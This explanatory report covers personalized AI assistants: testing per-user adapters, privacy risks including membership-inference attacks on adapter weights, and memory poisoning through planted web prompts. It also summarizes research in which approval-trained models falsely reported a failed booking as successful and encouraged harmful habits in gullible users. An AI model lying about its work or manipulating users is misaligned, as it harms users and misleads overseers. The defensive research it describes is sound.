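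These experiments used data written by a model, so they don't show that Ana's own messages could carry a hidden trait. The risk is more relevant if a provider trains her adapter on answers the assistant wrote for her. If those answers flattered her, deleting the flattering sentences might not stop the adapter from learning to flatter. That is a guess, since the experiments tested preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, not flattery. Activation comparison may help detect such a tendency, because it revealed the love of cats in the one subliminally trained model that Minder and colleagues examined.

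### Testing a million assistants

A provider can test a shared model once before release, and the results apply to everyone who uses it. Personalization requires more testing because each user's version can differ. Running the 3,202 items of the EMERGE benchmark on a million adapters would take 3.2 billion answers, and the provider would have to repeat the test whenever it trained the adapters further. Memories can also change after any conversation. Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours of automated conversations to examine two invented users on five assistants, though a provider with direct access to its own system could work much faster.

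A provider can test a random sample of adapters instead of every one. If it tests 3,000 and all of them pass, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand of all its adapters would fail. That is useful evidence about a shared method of making adapters. But with a million users, nearly a thousand adapters could still be bad, and the sample wouldn't show whether Ana's is one of them. The provider could reduce the risk by sampling more heavily among people with unusual preferences, since Dong and colleagues' results suggest that personal training is riskier for them.

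Automatic tests can cover more users. *MemAudit* (2026) uses synthetic users with known traits to check whether a memory system has captured what each user disclosed. All its profiles describe people in the United States, and the paper cautions against applying the results to multilingual users, very private users or people whose circumstances change quickly. No comparable test of large numbers of personal adapters seems to have been published.

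Automatic tests also raise false alarms. Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 is harmful, and a test catches 90 percent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Among a million adapters, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and also flag 19,980 harmless ones, so only about 4 percent of the flagged adapters would be harmful. A false alarm does little harm, though, because the provider can switch off the flagged adapter and give the user the shared model until it has run a fuller test.

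The 100 harmful adapters that the test missed are the greater worry. A provider could look for them by asking a few questions chosen for each user, with and without the adapter. Asking 20 questions ten times each way would take 400 answers per user, an eighth of what EMERGE requires. Ana's questions should cover penicillin and her blood-pressure tablets, because a mistake about either could do her the most harm.

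## Privacy: who can learn what the assistant knows

A provider that tests Ana's assistant with questions about penicillin has to know that penicillin matters to her. Checking for mistakes therefore gives people another reason to look at her records. What someone can learn about her depends on who they are and on whether her details are in a prompt, a memory store or an adapter.

### The provider and its staff

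When Ana uses a cloud assistant, the provider's computers receive all the text the model reads, including her profile, and her messages stay in the chat history until she or the provider deletes them. Memory adds a record that is shorter and much easier to search. An employee with access to six months of her chats would have to read through many unrelated messages to find her illness, but could find it at once by searching the memory store for "blood pressure". According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Dash and colleagues analyzed the ChatGPT memories of 80 people and found that 35 percent of them had health information saved.

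Users can also give a provider more personal information than they intend. Jarin and colleagues pasted notes and emails containing words such as "remember" into five assistants, then asked for help with the text. Copilot stored 65 percent of the personal details in the text, compared with 40 percent in ordinary conversation, and Claude stored 47 percent, compared with 31 percent. If Ana asks for help tidying a note that begins "remember to ask about my tablets", the assistant may treat the note as an instruction and store that detail.

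The provider needs Ana's messages to train her adapter and may keep them afterwards. An employee can't read the adapter itself, but anyone who can run it can test what it learned.

A provider can limit what it holds by filtering records before storing them. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", which a language model applied to each new record. Without the filter, the prototype kept everything. With it, the system could recall at most 15.6 percent of the facts that the rules prohibited, but it also lost about the same share of the facts they allowed. The health rule would also keep the assistant from storing Ana's allergy.

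### Courts and governments

A court can override a provider's privacy promises. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep some of the logs it had already saved. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million de-identified conversations, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

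The users whose chats were in the sample were not parties to the case. De-identification removes names and similar details, but Ana's family would still recognize a chat about leaving a father's birthday dinner over a steak, written by someone who was once hospitalized by penicillin. People seem to trust this safeguard a lot. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in which protections such as anonymization mattered more than the recipient's trustworthiness.

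A lawyer or police officer who obtained Ana's chats or memories could read them. If they obtained her adapter instead, they would need an expert to test it, and the result would be a probability. If the only copy of her memory is on her phone, they have to get it from her or the phone, so she will usually know about the demand.

### What the law counts as Ana's data

Data-protection law covers guesses as well as facts. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026), of the law firm ZwillGen, note that California's consumer privacy act expressly treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. If a system infers from a pharmacy receipt that Ana probably has high blood pressure, the law can regulate that inference just as it regulates a sentence she typed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and up to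 date. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, such as a partner's name that indicates sexual orientation, get the GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive data.

The form of storage also matters legally. Loomba and Leong note that a memory store may look to a lawyer much like any other customer database, with the usual duties of access, correction and security. The legal status of model weights is less settled. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, and that regulators have to judge this case by case. California amended its law to say that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it.

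Ana's adapter would probably fail the European test, because the provider trains it on her messages alone, stores it under her account and uses it to reproduce her preferences. In draft guidance that Jarin and colleagues quote, the British regulator accepts that correcting or erasing data in a model may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. Either step is much easier for an adapter with a single user than for a model with millions.

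### Other users, and anyone who gets hold of the weights

Chats and memories normally stay within one account, but the separation can fail. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. People who share an account also share its memory, so if Ana's father uses her account to ask about a headache, the assistant might tell him that the tablets she takes can cause one.

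A personal adapter reaches other people only if the server loads the wrong one or somebody copies the file. But some methods also train a shared part, such as a hypernetwork, on many users' histories. Someone with access to either set of weights could try a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If someone tests Ana's adapter for a message about blood-pressure tablets, a positive result suggests that she wrote it.

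The simplest attack measures the model's loss L on a text x, which is usually lower for text the model trained on. The trouble is that some text is easy for any model to predict. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, correct for this by comparing the adapted model with its base model, which never saw the private data. For the loss, this gives

score(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapted(x)

Suppose a stock phrase from a medicine leaflet has a loss of 1.2 both before and after training, while the loss on Ana's "The capsules do the job now" falls from 4.0 to 3.1. The leaflet phrase looks more like training data if an attacker checks only the adapted model, because its loss is lower. Subtracting the loss after training from the loss before gives the leaflet phrase a score of 0 and Ana's sentence 0.9. This requires the base model, but for open models an attacker who has the adapter can usually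 get that too, since the adapter doesn't work without it.

Ran and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on 8,000 medical exam questions for three passes, a conservative setting that limits how much the model memorizes. Their best attack, which applies the same subtraction to the least expected tokens, reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.775, compared with 0.689 without the base model. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect attack gets 1. An AUC of 0.775 does not mean that 77.5 percent of the texts the attack flags were in the training data.

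A newer attack makes the same comparison over short runs of tokens and counts how many runs suggest the text was in the training data, so a few technical terms can't dominate the result. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, report an average AUC of 0.839 over eleven datasets, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of texts from outside the training data, the attack caught 14.6 percent of training texts. If someone tested 10,000 sentences on Ana's adapter and she had written 100 of them, an attack this accurate would flag about 15 of hers and 99 others.

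Personal adapters may be easier targets than these because they can be trained with more passes over the data. The best attacks in *LoRA-Leak* came close to an AUC of 1 when the number of passes rose from three to ten, and Salemi and Zamani trained their personal adapters with 50. However, the attacker needs either the weights or the model's loss on each token, and an ordinary chat window doesn't show them.

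### Limiting what the weights reveal

Two simple changes to training make the attacks less accurate. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the best attack's AUC in *LoRA-Leak* by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality. Leaving two kinds of layer out of the adapter lowered it from 0.775 to 0.654 on the medical questions, but the model did somewhat worse on them.

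Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise during training so that the result depends very little on any one record. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results,

P(train(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(train(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a record can make a given result at most 1.1 times as likely, apart from a small extra allowance, δ. In Ran and colleagues' tests, differential privacy reduced the attacks' success to roughly that of guessing. But even at ε = 10, which gives weak protection, the model's loss on new medical questions rose from 0.950 to 1.090, and at ε = 0.1 it rose to 1.473. Training also took between 7 and 31 times as long.

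Those tests protected one record among thousands, but Ana's adapter is trained only on her records. If she mentions her blood pressure in 20 messages, protecting each message at ε = 0.1 protects the fact only at ε = 20 × 0.1 = 2, which allows it to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. The noise also degrades the adapter more when there are few records to average it out.

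If differential privacy covered all of Ana's messages together, rather than each one separately, her adapter could hardly be personal. It would have to come out nearly the same whether or not the system had trained on anything she wrote. Differential privacy suits the shared parts better, because a hypernetwork trained on a million people would work about as well without any one person's data.

### People the assistant writes to

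Ana asks her assistant to tell her manager that she can't make Thursday's meeting. It writes, "I have to see my doctor on Thursday about my blood-pressure prescription." This is true and would be fine in a message to her pharmacist, but it tells her manager about her health when she only asked to say that she couldn't attend.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information is subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Whether a disclosure breaks them depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it is passed on. A list of secrets can't capture these norms, because the same prescription can be appropriate in one email and not in another.

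Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a benchmark, *CIMemories*. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal details and 45 writing tasks each. One has mild hypertension, which belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. The model being tested gets all of a person's details in its prompt and writes the message. Beforehand, GPT-5 played three people with different attitudes to privacy and labeled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed.

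In the table, "violations" is the share of details that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, over all tasks and five attempts at each. "Completeness" is the average share of necessary details that the model included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
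| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 may have benefited from supplying the labels. Its violation rate rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40, and to 25.1 percent with five attempts at each task. The rate can't fall as tasks are added, because a detail counts as revealed after a single slip. This is realistic, since Ana can't take back an email. If each work email had a 2 percent chance of mentioning her prescription, the chance of at least one mention in 40 emails would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent.

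The models usually identified which area of life a task concerned but not which details it needed. When Ana asks for time off to see a doctor, her health is relevant, but "a medical appointment" is enough detail. Telling the models to protect privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

The newer HEAMS benchmark compares ways of supplying the details. It gave GPT-5.6 Luna 729 similar tasks with different memory systems:

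| Memory | Private details revealed | Helpful answers | Helpful with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| History in the prompt | 50.8% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall rule | 16.7% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Putting the user's history in the prompt leaked private information at almost the same rate as using facts extracted by Mem0. Without a rule limiting what they shared, all the memory systems produced fewer helpful, leak-free answers than the model with no memory. The recall rule has a language model check each retrieved memory and withhold sensitive ones unless the task clearly needs them. It raised the share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks to 46 percent, but 32 percent of all answers still leaked something.

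An assistant can also apply a user's stored preferences where they are inappropriate. *BenchPreS* tests whether models hold these preferences back in messages to third parties. In its tests, models that followed preferences more closely also misapplied them more often.

Such slips are harder to catch when an assistant can send messages. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails using prompts meant to draw out stored details. Gemini disclosed the details 31.9 percent of the time, and it disclosed 59 of 83 at least once, including a home address and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Because the prompts were meant to elicit disclosures, the 31.9 percent rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in normal use. Gemini mostly protected identifiers such as passport numbers, which suggests it is better at recognizing sensitive numbers than sensitive events.

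Adapters bring a different risk, because training can make a model worse at judging what to share. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,000 harmless office tasks in which the assistant used any emails and files it could reach without asking. On a test of what to disclose while using tools, accuracy fell by an average of 70.2 percent relative to the original models. Training on the same tasks with an assistant that asked first lowered it by less than 1.5 percent. Putting up to 256 examples of the overeager behavior in the prompt, instead of training on them, had no significant effect.

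Training on ordinary data also lowered accuracy. Sympathetic conversations about people's feelings lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 24.3 percent, while math problems lowered it by only 1.7 percent. Scores for refusing harmful tasks and for common sense hardly changed, so a provider that ran only those tests would miss the problem. None of these models was a personal adapter, but the most harmful examples were first-person accounts of emotions, preferences and experiences, which a personal chat history may well contain. Removing the worst tenth of the sympathetic conversations reduced the loss to 14.9 percent.

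### Keeping the profile on Ana's device

If the model, the memory and any adapter all run on Ana's phone, the provider sees nothing. Augenstein and colleagues' generated adapters fit this design, but a phone can run only a small model. Ana could instead store the adapter at home and use a large model on a server, but the server would need a copy of the adapter to apply it. The provider could then test the adapter's weights.

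Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, propose a compromise called P³. The server's model sees only the question and drafts ten tokens. A small model on the user's device, which can search her profile, then checks the draft token by token. It accepts a token t if

p(t) / p(t*) ≥ 0.05

where p is the probability that the small model assigns and t* is its own first choice. Otherwise it inserts t*, discards the rest of the draft and sends the text back for the server to continue. Suppose the draft of Ana's dinner idea says "chicken", to which the small model gives 1 percent, while it gives "chickpea" 40 percent. The ratio is 0.025, so "chickpea" goes in.

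The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 models on personal questions, scored from 0 to 1 by another model.

| Design | Score | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with profile | 0.395 | Nothing |
| Large model on the server, no profile | 0.424 | The question |
| P³ | 0.462 | The question and the edited answer |
| Large model on the server, with profile | 0.492 | The question and the relevant records |

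The small model did worse with the profile than the large one did without it. P³ recovered a little over half of the large model's gain from the profile, and the device generated only about 9 percent of the tokens.

The edited answer can still reveal something about the user. Given five options for a trait such as occupation or religion, GPT-4.2 picked the right one 55 percent of the time from the question and an unpersonalized answer, and 58.5 percent of the time with P³. That is a difference of seven cases in 200, which could be chance. But the test looked at one question at a time, and anyone with access to a year of Ana's dinner requests on the server could see that she avoids meat. P³ replaces phone numbers, email addresses and similar patterns with a placeholder before it sends text back, but it would leave "penicillin" in place because the word matches no such pattern. If Ana asks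 whether amoxicillin is safe with her allergy, the question itself reveals the allergy to the server.

P³ also needs a server that can continue from an edited token, which the commercial interfaces to GPT and Gemini didn't allow. In principle, homomorphic encryption could hide the question too, by letting the server compute on text it can't read. Salemi and Zamani say it often slows computation more than a thousandfold and that no major provider supports it.

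If Ana's memory is stored locally, the model on her phone can still find her prescription there and mention it in a work email to her manager. A small model may also be worse at judging what to leave out.

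## Manipulation through memories, training data and profiles

If a supplement seller can get one sentence, such as "Ana trusts this brand for heart health", into the memory of Ana's assistant, the assistant may recommend the brand for months. The seller can profit this way without reading anything in the memory. Another danger is that the assistant, or the company that runs it, can use what it knows about Ana to steer her.

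### How an outsider's text becomes Ana's preference

When Ana asks her assistant to summarize a web page, the model reads her request and the page as one stretch of text. Labels can mark which part is hers, but the model learned to follow them only through training, and it sometimes fails to. The step that saves memories has the same weakness. It searches the conversation for things worth keeping, and it can mistake a sentence on the page about what Ana likes for one she typed.

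If a page misleads the assistant in a single answer, Ana may catch the error because she has just seen the page. But a planted memory can affect the answer whenever she asks a related question, long after she has forgotten the page, and the model treats it as her own preference. If she asks about her blood pressure twice a month, one planted line could affect 24 answers in a year.

Companies have already tried to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported on February 10 that its security researchers had spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that looked helpful, such as one for summarizing a page. Most prompts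 were instructions to remember the company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive ones inserted whole passages of advertising.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many users' memories changed. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says several behaviors people had reported in its assistant, Copilot, no longer occur. But free tools make such attempts very cheap, so marketers have little reason to stop.

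### Why filters miss a plain lie

The prompts that Microsoft found contained commands, which a filter can look for, but a false statement can mislead an assistant without one. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 ordinary-sounding false memories to a standard test of long-term chat memory, three for each of 120 questions. They made up 1.2 percent of the stored text, but accuracy fell from 85 to 30 percent.

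The memory system in this test, which Karunanidhi's own company builds, screens everything before storing it. Its filter caught 83 percent of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false memories. To recognize them, it would have needed access to the right answers. If someone planted "Ana's allergy test came back negative", nothing in the wording would show that she never took one.

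*SMSR* (2026) proves a related limit. A fixed filter that judges a memory only by its content at retrieval cannot guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it, assuming the attacker can always write fluent text that the search will match to a given question. Such a filter may still stop careless attempts, but a guarantee requires the system to record where each memory came from when it stores the memory.

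### Recording the source, and what to do with it

A source label is useful only if it stays attached when the text is rewritten. Suppose the assistant reads the seller's page and writes a note, "This brand suits people with high blood pressure". A system that checks only who wrote the note would see the assistant as its author and treat the note as trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes that any note derived from untrusted text should inherit the untrusted label. The paper also warns that an attacker can plant several items to fake a consensus, so a system shouldn't treat agreement among untrusted memories as confirmation.

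The system then has to decide how much the label should matter. Karunanidhi's system adds a bonus for trusted sources to the search score, roughly

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

where w_s and w_t set the weight of each part. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is larger than w_t times the difference in trust, divided by w_s. With the original settings, a lead of 0.175 was enough. The planted memories gained 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defense made no detectable difference.

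Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until untrusted memories lost 0.245 points. With w_s at 0.45, they now needed a lead of 0.245/0.45, or about 0.54, which effectively excluded them. This raised accuracy from 32 to 70 percent when most of the untrusted text was harmless but unnecessary. When the true answers also came from untrusted sources, the search missed them on all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

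Ana would have the same problem if the hospital confirmed her allergy by email, because the email would arrive through the same channel as the seller's advertising. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this.

A stricter defense is to bar all outside text from memory, but that would keep out the hospital's letter as well as the seller's sentence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues for applying defenses when memories are written, with narrow rules about what the assistant may store and a separation between outside text and the user's own words. A rule milder than a ban could let the assistant store "An email from the hospital says Ana is allergic to penicillin" as a report, while letting only Ana set a preference or name a trusted source.

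The assistant could also ask the user before saving a memory. The 80 people who donated their ChatGPT memories for research had about 26 each, few enough to approve one by one. A system that keeps rewriting its memories in the background would have to ask far more often, and people who see many requests tend to accept them without reading. Asking only about memories based on outside text would reduce the number of requests, but asking still wouldn't stop a planted claim that Ana already believes.

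These defenses can also interfere when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations, using Mem0 and a small Gemini model. None detectably reduced accuracy, though the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Using all four together took 4.5 percent more tokens. But a filter that checked memories at retrieval, without access to the question or the original conversation, withheld at least one memory from 14.9 percent of questions. An audit of 50 such decisions found good grounds for only two. The missing memory usually didn't matter, but it would matter if it were the record of Ana's allergy.

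Bhowmik's source check blocked nothing and caused no loss, but the test counted every message as the user's own. Karunanidhi's results are a better guide to what users lose from such a check when their useful information arrives by email.

### Planted examples in training data

Ana's adapter is harder for an outsider to manipulate than her memory, because the planted text has to get into the provider's training data and survive any filtering. A provider that trains only on messages Ana typed would exclude most web pages, though not passages she pasted into the chat. One sentence among thousands in the training data also usually has less influence than a sentence retrieved into a prompt, but repetition during training can make up for some of the difference.

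Planted text that does get through is much harder to find, because Ana can't read her adapter and it may behave normally until she asks about the relevant subject. An adapter can also prolong the effect of a planted memory. Suppose her assistant follows a planted memory for months and the provider then trains her adapter on the assistant's answers. The adapter could learn to recommend the brand even if someone deleted the memory before the training.

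Manipulation can also happen through ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a user's feedback could, on purpose or by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only when given that user's profile. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular cue triggers. Anyone with access to Ana's account could rate answers in her name. It is unclear how many planted messages or ratings it would take to change a real person's adapter.

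### When the operator does the steering

The company that runs an assistant writes its instructions, so it doesn't need to plant anything. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much this can change what people choose. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". The last column shows how well people could name the promoted books afterward. Anyone who had noticed no promotion scored zero.

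| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels didn't reduce persuasion significantly. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. People may be more careful with choices that matter more than an e-book, such as medicine, but the result is still troubling for any personal agent whose provider earns a share of what it sells.

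The chatbot did this without a stored profile, using only what people told it while they were shopping. This result doesn't show whether months of memories would have made it more persuasive.

### Does personal information make persuasion stronger?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated political and social questions for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after debating it.

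With the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent without them. That made it the more persuasive of the two in 64.4 percent of the pairs that weren't tied. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9 percent, which could easily be chance. Human opponents who had the facts were not measurably more persuasive than those who didn't.

Only a comparison of GPT-4 with and without the personal facts can show whether personal data make AI more persuasive, although many people took this result as proof. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. By the corrected estimate, personal information raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent.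 The effect may be large or may not exist, and 150 debates of each kind are too few to tell.

A much larger set of experiments found that personalization had a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. They personalized in three ways, similar to those a provider could use for Ana: putting the person's opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuning models on personalized conversations, or using a personalized reward model to pick the most persuasive reply. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

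The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 81.2 percent figure comes from comparing an AI that has personal data with a human who has none, while the 0.43 points come from comparing AI with AI. Salvi and colleagues' corrected estimate for the AI-to-AI comparison is so uncertain that it's compatible with a small effect. Choosing the right argument for the listener may also have mattered more in the debates, because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per stage. Hackenburg's models had room for many facts, and the most persuasive conversations contained more than 25 checkable claims.

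Later work supports the view that quantity matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems beat elite debaters, whom the researchers had coached, by 4.1 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed. If an assistant can out-argue elite debaters with general facts, it has little to gain from knowing someone's age and party.

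In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a wrong profile can make a message less convincing.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is the closest test of memory. In the study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either a memory of earlier sessions, a profile from a survey, or no information about the person. Nobody had told it to persuade. People in all three groups grew closer to it at about the same rate, and neither kind of personalization made them accept impossible suggestions more often in a final task.

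People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The rate at which they revealed personal details also grew faster, although they didn't report this. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests, so they need repeating. If the second one holds, memory helps an assistant collect material for a more detailed profile.

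These experiments measure whether tailoring an argument to the listener makes it work better, but not the value of knowing whom to approach. A seller with access to an assistant's memory of Ana would learn that she already believes in the supplement and wants to stop taking her tablets, and would hardly need to persuade her. None of the studies gave a model months of private conversations and a reason to exploit them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) said in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their own earlier null result couldn't show that personalization doesn't work, because it came from a single model and way of prompting.

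### Training on approval

An assistant can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, over several rounds, each time using simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage people who wanted its support for a harmful habit.

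The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognize these users from the description of them in its context. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. The training objective helps to explain why so few users were enough. It is roughly

J = Σ_u p_u · E[ r_u(x, y) ]

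where p_u is the share of users of type u and r_u is the rating they give to answer y. If the model can tell the types apart, it can raise each term of the sum separately. A share of 2 percent makes the term small, but nothing pulls in the other direction, because flattering those users costs no approval from the other 98 percent.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this model. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the behavior, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to identify and remove harmful conversations helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the model from lying but led it to discourage the trip more subtly.

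All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the gameable ones to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Later evidence from real users shows that people sometimes reward answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, so approval in the moment was a poor guide to what they wanted.

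Human ratings don't always favor agreement, but ratings from ordinary users may be more likely to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at cases in which a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable than their rival was 23.4 percentage points higher than the share that were less agreeable. In a dataset from recruited annotators in five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

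Developers have met this problem in practice, most visibly in the 2025 GPT-4o update. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a public chatbot tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to reward flattery. After a failed experiment, the chatbot's developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

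These findings show that approval can reward harmful answers, but not that a deployed assistant has learned to single out vulnerable users, as the model in Williams and colleagues' simulation did.

### Whether per-user training would make it worse

Williams and colleagues expect separate adapters for each user to make these effects worse. The formula suggests why. A shared model can manipulate Ana only if it learns which users respond to manipulation and recognizes her as one of them. An adapter trained only on her ratings doesn't need to recognize her, because the sum has a single term and p_u is 1. If she rewards answers that praise her supplement, every rating on that subject pushes the adapter toward praising it.

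There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect. First, an adapter trained on the ratings of someone who rewards frank answers should become franker, so the harm would be limited to users whose ratings encourage it. Second, Ana would provide very little data. If she received ten answers a day and rated one in 20, the provider would have about 15 ratings a month, while the simulations used 128,000 starting situations.

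A provider could get around that shortage by training a personal reward model on Ana's few ratings and using it to score thousands of practice answers. Any mistake in the reward model would then shape the adapter much more than her own ratings could. If 3 of her 15 ratings praised the supplement and none rewarded a warning, the reward model might give low scores to every warning about her medicines.

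## Undoing personalization: correction, deletion and moving away

Somebody has to undo a mistake in Ana's assistant, whether it came from a seller, a bad guess or Ana herself. Suppose that in November she starts eating meat again and, after seeing her readings on a blood-pressure cuff, is convinced that the supplement can't replace her tablets. Her assistant still suggests chickpeas and treats the supplement as her medicine.

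She could correct the two items and leave everything else alone. She could remove the whole adaptation, which would fix both errors but also lose her preference for short answers and the record of her penicillin allergy. Or she could restore an earlier state, such as a copy of the assistant's memory of her from February, before she first mentioned being vegetarian. That would remove the outdated diet, but also everything useful she has said since, and the copy would still contain the supplement error if she was already praising the supplement in February.

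The two corrections also differ. "Ana is vegetarian" was true until November, so a line with a date can replace it. The claim about the supplement was never true, and Ana may want the assistant to remember that she changed her mind about it.

### What ends with the conversation

Context is the easiest to undo. If Ana removes "Suggest only vegetarian food" from her standing instructions and opens a new chat, the line has no further effect. She can also restore an old profile by pasting it back if she kept a copy.

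The provider may keep the text long after it stops affecting answers. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice for Gemini.

| Assistant | After the user deletes a chat | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Permanent deletion within 30 days | De-identified chats, and chats OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
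| Claude | Deletion from storage within 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged for breaking the rules |
| Gemini | Google's general deletion schedule | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |

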